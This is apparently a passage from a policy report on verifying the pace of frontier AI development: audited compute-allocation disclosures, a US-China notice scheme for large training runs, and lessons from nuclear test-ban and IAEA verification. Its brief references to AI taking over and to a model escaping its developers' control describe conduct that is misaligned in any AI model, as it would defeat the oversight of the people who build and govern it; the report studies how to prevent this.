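MIRI's draft and the certification plan by Trager and colleagues both reserve decisions for governments, though company engineers could advise on technical standards.

### What company leaders and staff asked for in July 2026

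On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The number of signatures passed 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and later reached 1,386. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people can understand or control it. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

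The 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* calls for the means to slow down without calling for a slowdown itself. It wants an international effort but does not propose an international body. It doesn't specify what companies would report, who would receive the reports or which countries would take part, and it doesn't commit any company to anything. It is much vaguer than the 2023 call for "something like an IAEA", which Ilya Sutskever helped write. Sutskever also signed the 2026 statement, and added in a personal comment that the effort would work only if it was international. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

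On 4 June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman talked to the White House about tools for pacing (Axios, *AI's manifesto war*, 2026). But in November, Leicht complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody yet knew what pacing meant or how it would work.

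### Publishing an audited breakdown of compute

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, offered an answer that month: verified compute allocation disclosures, or VCAD. Companies would regularly publish how they divide their compute between purposes, and independent auditors would check the figures. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe the procedure:

1. The company logs everything its chips do, in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour. The log also records details such as the user, the type of chip and whether the results will help train a future model.

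2. The company converts the hours into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents.

3. AI software and employees sort the work by purpose. Anything that makes AI more capable counts as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. Idle chips have their own category.

4. The company publishes the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods and an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of about 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities research.

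5. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen give an invented example of a company that shifts its compute away from capabilities research:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | about 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
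| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows both help to make AI more capable, so together they give the total for capabilities, which falls from 66 to 20 percent. If the company has a million H100 equivalents, they provide 336 million GPU-hours in two weeks:

Before: 336 million × 0.66 ≈ 222 million GPU-hours on capabilities

After: 336 million × 0.20 ≈ 67 million GPU-hours on capabilities

The company keeps all its chips running and uses most of the compute to serve paying customers, which makes the plan easier to accept than a ban. However, limiting the share of compute that goes to capabilities research does not limit the amount. If the company expanded to 3.3 million chips, 20 percent of them would do as much capabilities research as before.

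Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, so they say governments should use it to agree on something more durable. They have little confidence in any single detail of the plan, which they published quickly because they consider the problem urgent.

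### How accurate would the figures be?

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic procedure could verify a slowdown, because a company would have strong reasons to cheat once the limits became costly. It could use another company's compute, for example, or label capabilities research as something else. They estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even when companies have these reasons to cheat.

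If that means 6 percent of the company's total compute, a company that reported 20 percent for capabilities might really be using 26 percent. That would still be far below 66 percent, so the disclosure would be good evidence of a slowdown. It would be much less useful for enforcing a strict limit on training. In the example, 6 percent is 60,000 chips. At 40 percent utilization, they could perform:

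60,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 14 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is 29 times the top limit in MIRI's draft, every two weeks.

Lifland points out that auditors would have to check that the compute they can see matches the published breakdown, and that the company has no other compute that they can't see. The second check is harder for a private auditor, who has no power to search for hidden data centers, though a chip register would help a great deal.

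The figures firms report would be much less useful if no one audited them. Chaudhury, in *From Claim to Check*, examined 61 public claims by 12 AI developers and found that outsiders could directly verify only 21 percent of them from the information released.

### Who could make companies publish?

Disclosure would be voluntary at first. Dean and Larsen hope that companies would compete to show they were acting responsibly, but a company behind its rivals might prefer to keep quiet and catch up. The disclosures would initially go into the safety frameworks that large developers publish under SB 53, a California law. Later, companies could report the figures in their financial reports or under a separate legal requirement, with serious penalties for lying.

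Governments could also receive the auditors' findings. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, describes a proposed US law under which independent verifiers would assess the most powerful models and report to a federal agency at least twice a year. If the agency also received compute figures, it could pass them to an international body, much as national authorities pass on chemical declarations. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) similarly suggests starting with domestic rules and coordinating internationally later.

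The three routes give companies different duties:

| Question | Through governments | Directly to the body | Published and audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is legally bound? | States by treaty, and companies by national law | States by treaty, and companies by national law or contract | Nobody at first |
| Can a company refuse? | Yes, but the government can seek a warrant or penalty | It can disconnect equipment, but the body would notice | Yes, until a law requires disclosure |
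| Can it sit on governing organs? | No, if the body copies the OPCW | Only if the treaty allows it | There is no international organ |
| What if it operates in several countries? | Each government reports its own part | The body can combine the data | The company can publish one worldwide figure |

### One training run in three countries

Suppose an American company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, divided equally among data centers in the United States, Norway and the United Arab Emirates. A treaty requires governments to declare training runs above 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If each government counts only the computation on its own territory, each counts 10²⁵ FLOP, and none has to declare the run.

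Chemical declarations are less vulnerable to this trick, because each plant has its own output and a fixed location. An AI treaty could give every training run an identification number and require each of the three governments to report its share. It could also make the American government responsible for reporting the company's worldwide total, but Norway and the Emirates might object to American officials collecting data from their territory.

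An international body that received data directly could add up the three parts itself, if all three countries allowed the data to leave. A public disclosure would also include the whole run, because it would cover the company rather than one country. But if the company rented the Norwegian chips, the treaty or the auditor would need a rule about whether the company or the data center's owner counts them. Otherwise, both might report the same GPU-hours, or neither might report them.

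## Could the United States and China monitor each other without a global body?

American and Chinese companies train most frontier models, so their governments could agree to monitor each other without involving other countries. This would be simpler to negotiate than a worldwide treaty, and each country's intelligence services already study the other. MIRI's draft also starts with the United States and China, but it would put them in charge of a worldwide ban. A more modest agreement would let both keep building larger models as long as they told each other first.

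### Notice of large training runs

Daley (2026) works through an agreement of this kind in *Proving the Negative*. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, calls it a reference case for testing ideas, not for direct use.

The United States and China would each allow a training run above an agreed amount of compute only if the country declared it before it started and let it be monitored. National law would require AI developers, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records, which reveal any later changes. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would receive a narrow selection of these records and compare them with chip inventories and other evidence. If the evidence suggested a breach, the secretariat could request managed access, a visit under conditions that protect unrelated secrets. The two governments would agree in advance which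 breaches were serious and what would happen after one.

The agreement is meant to give each government warning of what the other is doing. A government that fears being surprised may start an expensive emergency program of its own, and reliable notice could make that unnecessary. The agreement would not cap the size of a training run.

The warning has to arrive before the model is finished. Daley doesn't give a threshold, so suppose it is 10²⁶ FLOP. A company secretly trains a model the size of Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) on 100,000 chips as fast as an H100, at 40 percent utilization:

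Time to cross the threshold: 10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 29 days

Time to finish: 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 145 days

The secretariat would have 116 days to notice the breach before the model was complete. If the company used a million chips, the secretariat would have less than 12 days, and quarterly records would probably arrive too late. Daley therefore wants evidence from chips during training, a fast procedure for challenges, and penalties that increase in steps, such as extra inspections followed by loss of market access.

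Both governments would also have to want the warning. Daley thinks this is plausible if neither expects a short lead to become permanent. If the leader thought a few months' head start could decide the race, it would lose an advantage by announcing its plans, though the country behind would still want to hear them. Daley assumes a shared interest without trying to prove it exists. This assumption becomes harder to defend as AI does more AI research, because a small lead could then grow by itself.

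### Three inspections or seven?

Daley's main historical lesson comes from early 1963, when Washington and Moscow were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have provided reassurance, but they could also have been used for spying. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The talks failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

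According to Daley, both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. An invented example shows why technical evidence could not have settled the dispute. Suppose that 50 suspicious tremors occur in a year, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose which tremors to investigate at random. Three visits would include at least one secret test about 28 percent of the time, and seven visits about 55 percent of the time. Seven is better for the inspecting side, but a government must still judge whether a 55 percent chance of catching a cheater is enough, and how much spying to tolerate to get it.

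AI negotiators would have to make similar judgments about how large an undeclared training run the system must detect, how reliably and how soon. Rivals can sometimes settle such questions. After failing in 1963, Washington and Moscow accepted on-site inspections in the 1987 INF Treaty. But an AI agreement delayed by 24 years would be of little use.

### How solving one problem can worsen another

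Daley draws three warnings from research on arms control, and argues that in AI the problems behind them make each other worse.

One problem is that access that reassures a rival also exposes secrets. Daley takes this point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, fixed and fairly easy to recognize from outside, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may hold unrelated trade secrets. AI falls between the two. A large data center is visible, but the same chips can serve customers, analyze intelligence and train a new model. A monitor who checked how many chips were in use and how they were connected could also learn how quickly a country could mobilize its compute and which buildings it used for secret work.

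Software that can detect a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking reports, so better technology does not necessarily make monitoring less revealing. A series of simple totals might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if an analyst combines them with satellite images, power data and job advertisements. The monitoring country can also keep the reports and study them with stronger AI years later, so the other country has to guess what they might eventually reveal.

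In Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, political leaders decide how much verification is adequate. During the test ban debates, opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but nobody knew how practical it was. Opponents chose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest, while supporters emphasized the difficulties of cheating and the consequences of being caught. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise treat every imaginable way to hide a training run as proof that verification is impossible.

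Here is an invented example of how these problems could interact. China has a million chips, and the threshold is again 10²⁶ FLOP. At first, China reports on every building in enough detail to leave only 10,000 chips unexplained. At 40 percent utilization, those chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, which is too little for a forbidden run. Chinese officials then learn that American analysts can use the reports to predict when Chinese companies will release new models, so China starts to report only national totals. That leaves 50,000 chips unexplained, which could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same period. American critics say that the agreement is unverifiable and demand more inspections. China takes the demand as further evidence of spying, and the two countries end up further from an agreement even though neither has cheated.

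Others are more hopeful that technology can prevent this. An article in Lawfare argues that cryptography would let the United States and China verify each other's compliance with an AI treaty without revealing secrets. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in Beijing writes that a developer can prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing its model's weights or data.

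If that works on a large scale, countries would have less reason to restrict their reports. But the hardware is unfinished, and a proof about declared chips does not cover hidden ones. Daley adds that a cryptographic proof cannot determine how much remaining risk a government should accept, or who should interpret ambiguous evidence. This seems right, although nobody has measured how strong the vicious circle would be in practice.

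Daley suggests two ways to slow it down. The first, which Daley calls filterability, is that the secretariat should be able to separate the fact it needs from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what the secretariat collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks. It is still unknown whether they could do the same for a whole monitoring system that a hostile government was trying to exploit.

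The second is to test methods of cheating before a dispute arises. Both sides would agree on the assumptions, other researchers would repeat the tests, and a panel that both sides trusted would handle the sensitive ones. The panel could publish its conclusions and margins of error without revealing how to cheat. A politician who wanted more access would then need evidence that the existing checks were too weak. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) draws a related lesson from nuclear verification, that good verification avoids planning around the worst case.

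### Research that both sides could trust

Some American and Chinese researchers are already studying this question together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has twelve authors from the United States, China and elsewhere, draws on past cooperation to examine what the two countries could and could not verify about each other's AI. The Safe AI Forum published the paper on 24 November 2026.

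They begin by turning broad goals, such as developing AI responsibly, into claims specific enough to check. For example, a claim that the chips in a certain building did no training run above 10²⁶ FLOP in March can be checked because it specifies the place, the period and the amount.

Shih and colleagues discuss three approaches to checking such claims, which they consider complementary: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Methods from other designs can illustrate the differences. Inspectors who visit a data center and read its logs provide oversight, a cryptographic record of which computation took place is a form of proof, and network taps and power meters are part of the infrastructure. Combining the approaches could fill some of the gaps in each. For example, an inspector might notice an extra cable that a cryptographic record would not show, while the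 record could cover the weeks between visits.

Shih and colleagues caution that these methods are at different stages of development. They want more research and testing, along with discussions with governments and industry, before anyone settles on a practical arrangement. They also consider how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust, since each would have good reason to suspect a monitoring device that only the other had designed.

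Verification may be one of the easier subjects for rivals to study together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes it as well suited to such cooperation. A better tamper-proof seal, for instance, would not help either country train a more powerful model. Joint work on data centers would be more sensitive, since it could reveal their weak points.

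Panda wants the technical work to start now, even if a political agreement looks unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. Daley wants joint testing to begin before governments become attached to their negotiating positions. The testing could start with separate national exercises or unofficial ones, run in short cycles so that researchers can revise them as AI changes. Developers, chipmakers, cloud companies and independent scientists would test what each method detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

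The comparison of proposals by Koopmanschap and Barten does not cover how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home. A bilateral agreement would depend on these checks more than on almost anything else. For example, Chinese inspectors might confirm that an American regulator had collected every report, but they would also need to know whether it had ignored a false one.

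### What have the governments agreed?

The two governments have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about incidents. By early December 2026, neither had published any arrangement to monitor the other's chips or training runs.

A mismatch between the delegations hampered the US-China meeting in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, while China's team included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. In early September 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported plans for the first official talks devoted only to AI since Donald Trump returned to office.

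Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington. They did not sign a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but they set up a regular dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts, which are nearly identical except that the American text has "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text has "AI".

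A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side said that time was very short at the September talks, so both governments mainly set out their positions and concerns and planned to take up specific issues in November. This account comes from Yuyuan Tantian's *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026), a Chinese article about the "low-hanging fruit" of AI cooperation between the two countries.

The article also describes a vocabulary problem. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", which English-speaking AI researchers treat as separate subjects. According to the article, Americans worry more about a catastrophe for humanity, while Chinese officials and researchers worry more about specific risks from AI in use. An incident channel could easily fail if the two sides disagreed about what counted as a serious incident.

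Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would share methods of testing advanced models and create a direct channel for alerts (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The plan did not include a commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). On 20 November, after the meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

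The incident channel is much less demanding than Daley's reference case:

| Question | Daley's reference case | The official incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| When does one side inform the other? | Before a large training run | When a serious incident occurs |
| Where does the information come from? | Companies' records, as well as chip inventories and other monitoring | Not specified in public |
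| Who checks it? | A joint secretariat | Nobody, as far as the public statements show |
| What happens next? | Requests for access and agreed consequences | Not specified in public |

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not say who would staff the channel. The channel could still be useful if a model escaped its developers' control or helped someone attack another country's computers. But a government would probably not report a secret training run that was going well, so it cannot give the kind of warning Daley has in mind.

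The dialogue could become more ambitious, but Brookings recommends exchanging best practices instead of seeking a deal like an arms control treaty. It also lists difficult questions the talks need to address, such as American controls on chip exports and China's access to American models. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September that new guardrails were unappealing because they might endanger America's lead. Daley would expect this attitude from a leader who thinks the lead is worth protecting.

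### Why two countries are not enough

Daley leaves other countries out of the reference case to keep it simple, but acknowledges that a real system would need help from countries that host chips, cloud services or parts of a training run. Suppose a Chinese company rents 50,000 chips in the United Arab Emirates. An agreement that covered only data centers in China and the United States would exclude those chips. An agreement that covered Chinese companies everywhere would still need the Emirates to let someone check the records.

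The secretariat's chip inventories would also depend on other countries. TSMC's production records in Taiwan would be among the best evidence of how many chips exist, but China would probably object to treating Taiwan as a separate party to an agreement. The secretariat might be able to get the records directly from TSMC, though a promise between the United States and China would not be enough to guarantee that TSMC supplied them.

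Countries in this position might have to accept monitoring without getting much influence over it. *Who Watches the Watchers?* (2026), a study that began at a hackathon held by the research group Apart Research, looked for signs of this problem in earlier treaties. Meenakshi Neeharika Mangipudi, who did the quantitative work, coded 128 arms control agreements from a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre on three dimensions:

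- Access means the power to observe and inspect another party's activities.
- Recourse means the right to dispute what the monitors conclude.
- Burden means how much a party has to report and do in order to comply.

Agreements that scored higher on access also tended to score higher on burden, but their recourse scores did not rise as much. Most of the agreements had no strong verification and relied on talks and declarations. Bilateral agreements tended to have more inspection and heavier obligations, while multilateral ones gave members more chances to consult each other but weaker powers to inspect.

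This is useful evidence that negotiators often neglect the right to challenge a finding. The scores record whether a treaty has a mechanism, not which countries it affects, so they don't show that the neglect was unfair in every case. The study gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example. Its mechanisms look fairly mild on paper, but it puts the burden of inspection on countries without nuclear weapons and exempts the arsenals of countries that have them. The study therefore also examines whether a system's authority rests on consent and whether a country can leave without losing everything.

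The nuclear test ban shows that a treaty can combine strong monitoring with a right to challenge findings. All members receive the raw sensor data, so an accused country can do its own analysis and dispute someone else's.

In a bilateral system, the United States and China would each have some protection from unfair treatment because they could block the secretariat or withhold their own records. The Emirates could do neither. They might have to give the secretariat records from their data centers, accept its findings and risk losing access to chips, under rules they had no part in writing. The study argues that such systems don't last, and cites India, which rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory and then built nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because a country can't protect itself from uncontrolled AI by building its own. But it could still refuse to cooperate,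 which would attract developers looking for somewhere to hide a training run.

More members would make the agreement harder to negotiate and could change how it worked. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Watches?* that whether an agreement was bilateral or multilateral best predicted its type of inspection. As a compromise, the United States and China could make most decisions but give host countries the records from their own territory, a right to answer accusations and a vote on inspections there. The vote could delay inspections, a serious problem if a million chips could finish a forbidden run within 12 days of crossing the threshold. A host country might therefore have to let inspectors in first and challenge their findings afterward.

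## Which designs explicitly borrow from the test ban?

Few designs for monitoring AI explicitly borrow from the test ban. The clearest case is a proposal on an Uppsala University blog, which names the CTBTO as a source for its monitoring network. Other documents mention test-ban treaties only to show that governments have accepted something similar before. Several more share features with the test ban's network but credit the IAEA or name no source. These similarities are weak evidence of borrowing, because almost any system for continuous monitoring would use sensors that report to a central office.

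### The Uppsala proposal

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, assume that governments have already agreed on an AI treaty and ask how inspection would work. They wrote the post after a two-day event in April 2026, at which about 60 arms control professionals, students and early-career researchers studied treaty data from Uppsala's Alva Myrdal Centre. They want a new organization and would not give the IAEA extra duties. The organization would follow the OPCW as an institution, especially in how it deals with industry, and would take lessons from the CTBTO for its monitoring. It would have three layers:

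1. A Global AI Monitoring Network would continuously gather data from power grids, records of chip exports, patterns in how customers' software uses cloud services, and readings that companies send voluntarily.

2. Inspectors would visit a site when the network showed an anomaly or a member state asked them to. They would also make routine visits to the most important sites.

3. Some anomalies in computing would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another.

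The first two layers take their order from the test ban, with remote monitoring first and inspectors later. The automatic trigger departs from the test ban, which requires 30 of 51 Council members to approve each inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want the trigger because governments have historically not requested challenge inspections when a great power protected the suspect. An automatic trigger would also remove a serious weakness of MIRI's draft, in which the United States and China could each veto an inspection at home.

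A trigger would need careful tuning, though. Suppose that the network covers 1,000 data centers and wrongly flags each one on 0.1 percent of days, the rate that Kimpson and colleagues reached in simulations of power monitoring:

1,000 data centers × 0.001 × 365 days = 365 false alarms a year

The organization would have to send inspectors somewhere every day even if nobody cheated. It could borrow another step from the test ban and ask for an explanation first, but that would give a cheater time to remove evidence. The proposal leaves tuning the inspection trigger to later work. Governments would probably fight hard over the setting, since whoever chose it would largely decide which countries got inspected.

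The data would also be less trustworthy than the test ban's. Seismic stations measure waves that a tester cannot stop, but most of the AI network's data would come from grid operators, customs offices and cloud companies, any of which could withhold or alter it. Companies could also stop sending the voluntary readings at any time. Until the organization had its own meters, its network would work more like frequent declarations than like the IMS.

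Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge other problems with the comparison. Sarin has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability was dangerous. AI also changes much faster than chemical weapons do, with capabilities changing in cycles of 6 to 24 months, while the OPCW still largely uses its 1997 procedures.

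The other problem is pay, since IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An AI body with 100 inspectors, about as many as the OPCW has, would spend $50 million a year if it paid each of them $500,000. That is about half of what the CTBTO budgeted for all its verification work in 2020, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023). Governments that fear a catastrophe could easily afford this, but international organizations rarely pay such salaries.

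### What can 99 compliance mechanisms show?

The proposal rests partly on a count of past treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They recorded whether members inspected each other, created a new inspectorate, or used inspectors from an existing organization.

In bilateral treaties, the members inspected each other in 95 percent of cases. Inspectors working for an organization appeared in 4.9 percent of bilateral cases and 47.4 percent of multilateral ones. The proposed explanation is that two countries can manage mutual inspections, but hundreds of such arrangements would be very hard to coordinate. Findings from a neutral secretariat are also harder to dismiss as political.

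The post gives only percentages. But if every mechanism was either bilateral or multilateral, just one pair of counts fits a total of 99:

3 of 61 bilateral mechanisms = 4.9 percent

18 of 38 multilateral mechanisms = 47.4 percent

The gap is wide enough to be convincing, but 20 of the 38 multilateral mechanisms would have done without institutional inspectors. The count therefore shows that multilateral treaties often use such inspectors, but not that they need them. The 99 mechanisms are also not independent choices. They average three per treaty, and a few treaties with long verification sections could account for much of the pattern.

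The count also records what negotiators chose, which may differ from what worked. Baker found that inspectors working under the IAEA's basic agreements, which covered only declared sites, missed secret nuclear facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. The IAEA later negotiated stronger agreements that let inspectors look beyond declared sites.

Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspected each other. This is the best support in the data for making continuous monitoring the main layer. It shows that permanent organizations can run such systems, though perhaps only because they are the ones that can afford permanent equipment.

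The last count is more doubtful. The database has ten clauses that forbid interference with national technical means, such as satellites, and seven that forbid concealment, all in bilateral treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore conclude that a multilateral AI treaty that protected national monitoring would be novel. But MIRI's commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points to similar language in Article IV of the CTBT, a multilateral treaty. The count may have left that article out or classified it differently. Either way, the test ban seems to offer a model for such a clause in an AI treaty.

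### Should countries without frontier labs lead?

In a September 2026 article, the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites Australia's political role in the 1996 test ban to argue that countries without frontier AI companies can lead on verification. The test ban negotiators worked by consensus, so a single state could block the text indefinitely. Australia, which has no nuclear weapons, broke the stalemate by taking the draft directly to the United Nations General Assembly.

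The argument is mainly about incentives. A country with frontier labs might inspect them leniently, or use inspections to learn how its rivals train their models. Australia has no frontier lab to favor and no leading project that could use a rival's secrets. The article concedes that Beijing is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral, so it presents Australia as a credible contributor to a larger body rather than as an impartial judge.

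Australia hosts 21 IMS facilities, the third most of any country, and they cover stretches of ocean and Antarctica for which there are few other possible hosts. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office, which oversees the country's nuclear and chemical obligations, also does research on verification. Australia's AI Safety Institute has contacts with frontier labs but no explicit verification role, and nothing connects the two offices. The Lowy Institute article proposes that they jointly design a research program and open it to universities, start-ups and data center operators. Some of Australia's 160 data centers, or the 90 in development, could volunteer to test monitoring equipment.

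This is a sensible plan for developing the technology, but the comparison has weaknesses. Australia's seismic stations are valuable because they can detect explosions in other countries, while a power meter in an Australian data center measures only that data center. Australia could test equipment and train inspectors, but it could not monitor American or Chinese training runs from home.

The other weak point is that adopting a treaty does not bring it into force. Australia got the test ban text adopted, but the treaty still lacks ratification by the United States, Russia and China, among others. Smaller countries could write a good AI treaty and still fail to get the countries with most of the chips to ratify it.

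### Precedents in other designs

MIRI's draft uses test bans only as precedents. It cites the CTBT once, for the clause on national technical means, and the 1974 treaty for the idea of a numerical cap. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests because they were hard to detect, and the draft cites it to support the option of phasing in AI rules, starting with the clusters that are easiest to find. In one schedule, governments would register clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Registering the smallest covered clusters, down to 16 chips, could take two years.

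That lesson is useful for deciding what to regulate first, but it doesn't involve the test ban's sensors. For monitoring sites, MIRI's draft relies more on the INF Treaty, under which 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and checked the trucks that left it. The draft treats this as a precedent for measuring a data center's power, heat and network traffic from its perimeter, although it says inspectors would also need to go inside. The precedent is weakened by the fact that, as Baker notes, the New START treaty dropped this kind of monitoring, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

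Baker, who later led the study of six verification layers, gives the test ban more attention than most in a 2023 report, which examines the IMS alongside the IAEA's inspections and the treaties between Washington and Moscow. But the precedents for its main lessons for AI come from the inspections and the bilateral treaties. For example, governments might agree to disclose where their data centers are, because nearly all of them have disclosed their nuclear energy facilities and the two superpowers disclosed their nuclear weapon bases. This choice of precedents makes sense, since the report concentrates on verification equipment inside chips, which somebody has to inspect in person.

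The case studies in *Governing dual-use technologies*, by Wasil and colleagues, cover the IAEA, the OPCW, the START treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement (a voluntary group that coordinates export controls), but not the test ban. They probably left it out because they were interested in technologies with both civilian and military uses, and the test ban forbids an act rather than regulating a technology.

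Al Ramiah and colleagues call the IAEA "a vital role model" for governing compute. Their system would imitate its overlapping checks with customer identification at cloud companies, tracking of important components, readings from tamper-resistant chips, physical audits, and possibly satellite and energy monitoring. They credit the IAEA with uncovering Iran's undeclared enrichment facilities, but an Iranian opposition group exposed the program in 2002 and inspectors then confirmed it. Their other example, North Korea, is better because the IAEA's own inspections showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared.

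Trager and colleagues base their certification body mainly on organizations that deal with aviation, shipping and money laundering, rather than on the test ban. Daley draws on test-ban history, but as a warning about how the 1963 talks failed.

### Twenty-four IAEA tools

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, takes no position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". The paper goes through 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate countries' nuclear programs and looks for an AI equivalent of each. It does not discuss the test ban. Krawec rates the tools by how complex they would be, whether they need international cooperation, who would want to use them and how soon they could start. The paper discusses three in detail:

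| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System | A public database of news, company announcements, research papers, patents and hardware shipments | High, because it needs nobody's permission |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme | Developers publish more about their compute use, incidents and outside audits | Medium, because companies have to agree |
| Physical Inventory Listing | A confidential list of all the hardware in a data center | Low, because it requires an authority that can compel companies to report |

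The database would be fairly cheap to run. The IAEA's internal version collects new material twice a day, and software labels each item by country and facility and predicts its relevance. Analysts then confirm or discard the items, which takes each analyst between five minutes and an hour a day. Unlike the IAEA's database, the AI database would be open to everyone.

That openness brings it closer to the test ban than to the IAEA, although Krawec does not make the comparison. Every government could see the same evidence and analyze it independently. But the database would contain only public information, so it would probably miss a secret training run. The hardware inventory would be much better evidence, but Krawec would have companies submit it privately to the monitoring body.

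Krawec thinks the IAEA works largely because its analysts compare what states report, what inspectors measure and what other sources show. An AI body could do the same with company declarations, readings from data centers and public records. Such comparisons do not depend on anything unique to nuclear material, so they are probably the part of the IAEA's method that would transfer best.

### Which test-ban features do AI designs adopt?

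The table compares the test ban's main features with the closest versions in AI designs:

| Test-ban feature | Closest AI version | Do its designers credit the test ban? |
|---|---|---|
| Stations fixed by treaty | MIRI's draft requires declared sites, but each government would list its own | No. They cite naval and START treaties |
| Common technical standards | MIRI's technical body would choose the methods, but could vary them for sensitive sites | No |
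| Continuous data flow | The Uppsala network; on-site monitoring in MIRI's draft; chip readings in the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues | Only in the Uppsala proposal. The others cite the IAEA |
| Equal access to raw data | No full match. MIRI's draft gives everything to two countries | No |
| A secretariat that does not judge | A partial match in MIRI's draft, where the Executive Council rules on violations | No. They cite the Chemical Weapons Convention |
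| Help for national analysis centers | The Lowy Institute's plan would build expertise in one country | Not for this feature |
| Inspection as a last step | The Uppsala proposal, apart from its routine visits | Yes |
| Operation before entry into force | Preparatory stages in MIRI's draft; Baker's incomplete early system | Not specifically |

Continuous data flow is the most popular feature, but a design that includes it may not have borrowed it from the test ban. The IAEA also monitors constantly. It operates more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, along with over 23,000 seals on material and equipment.

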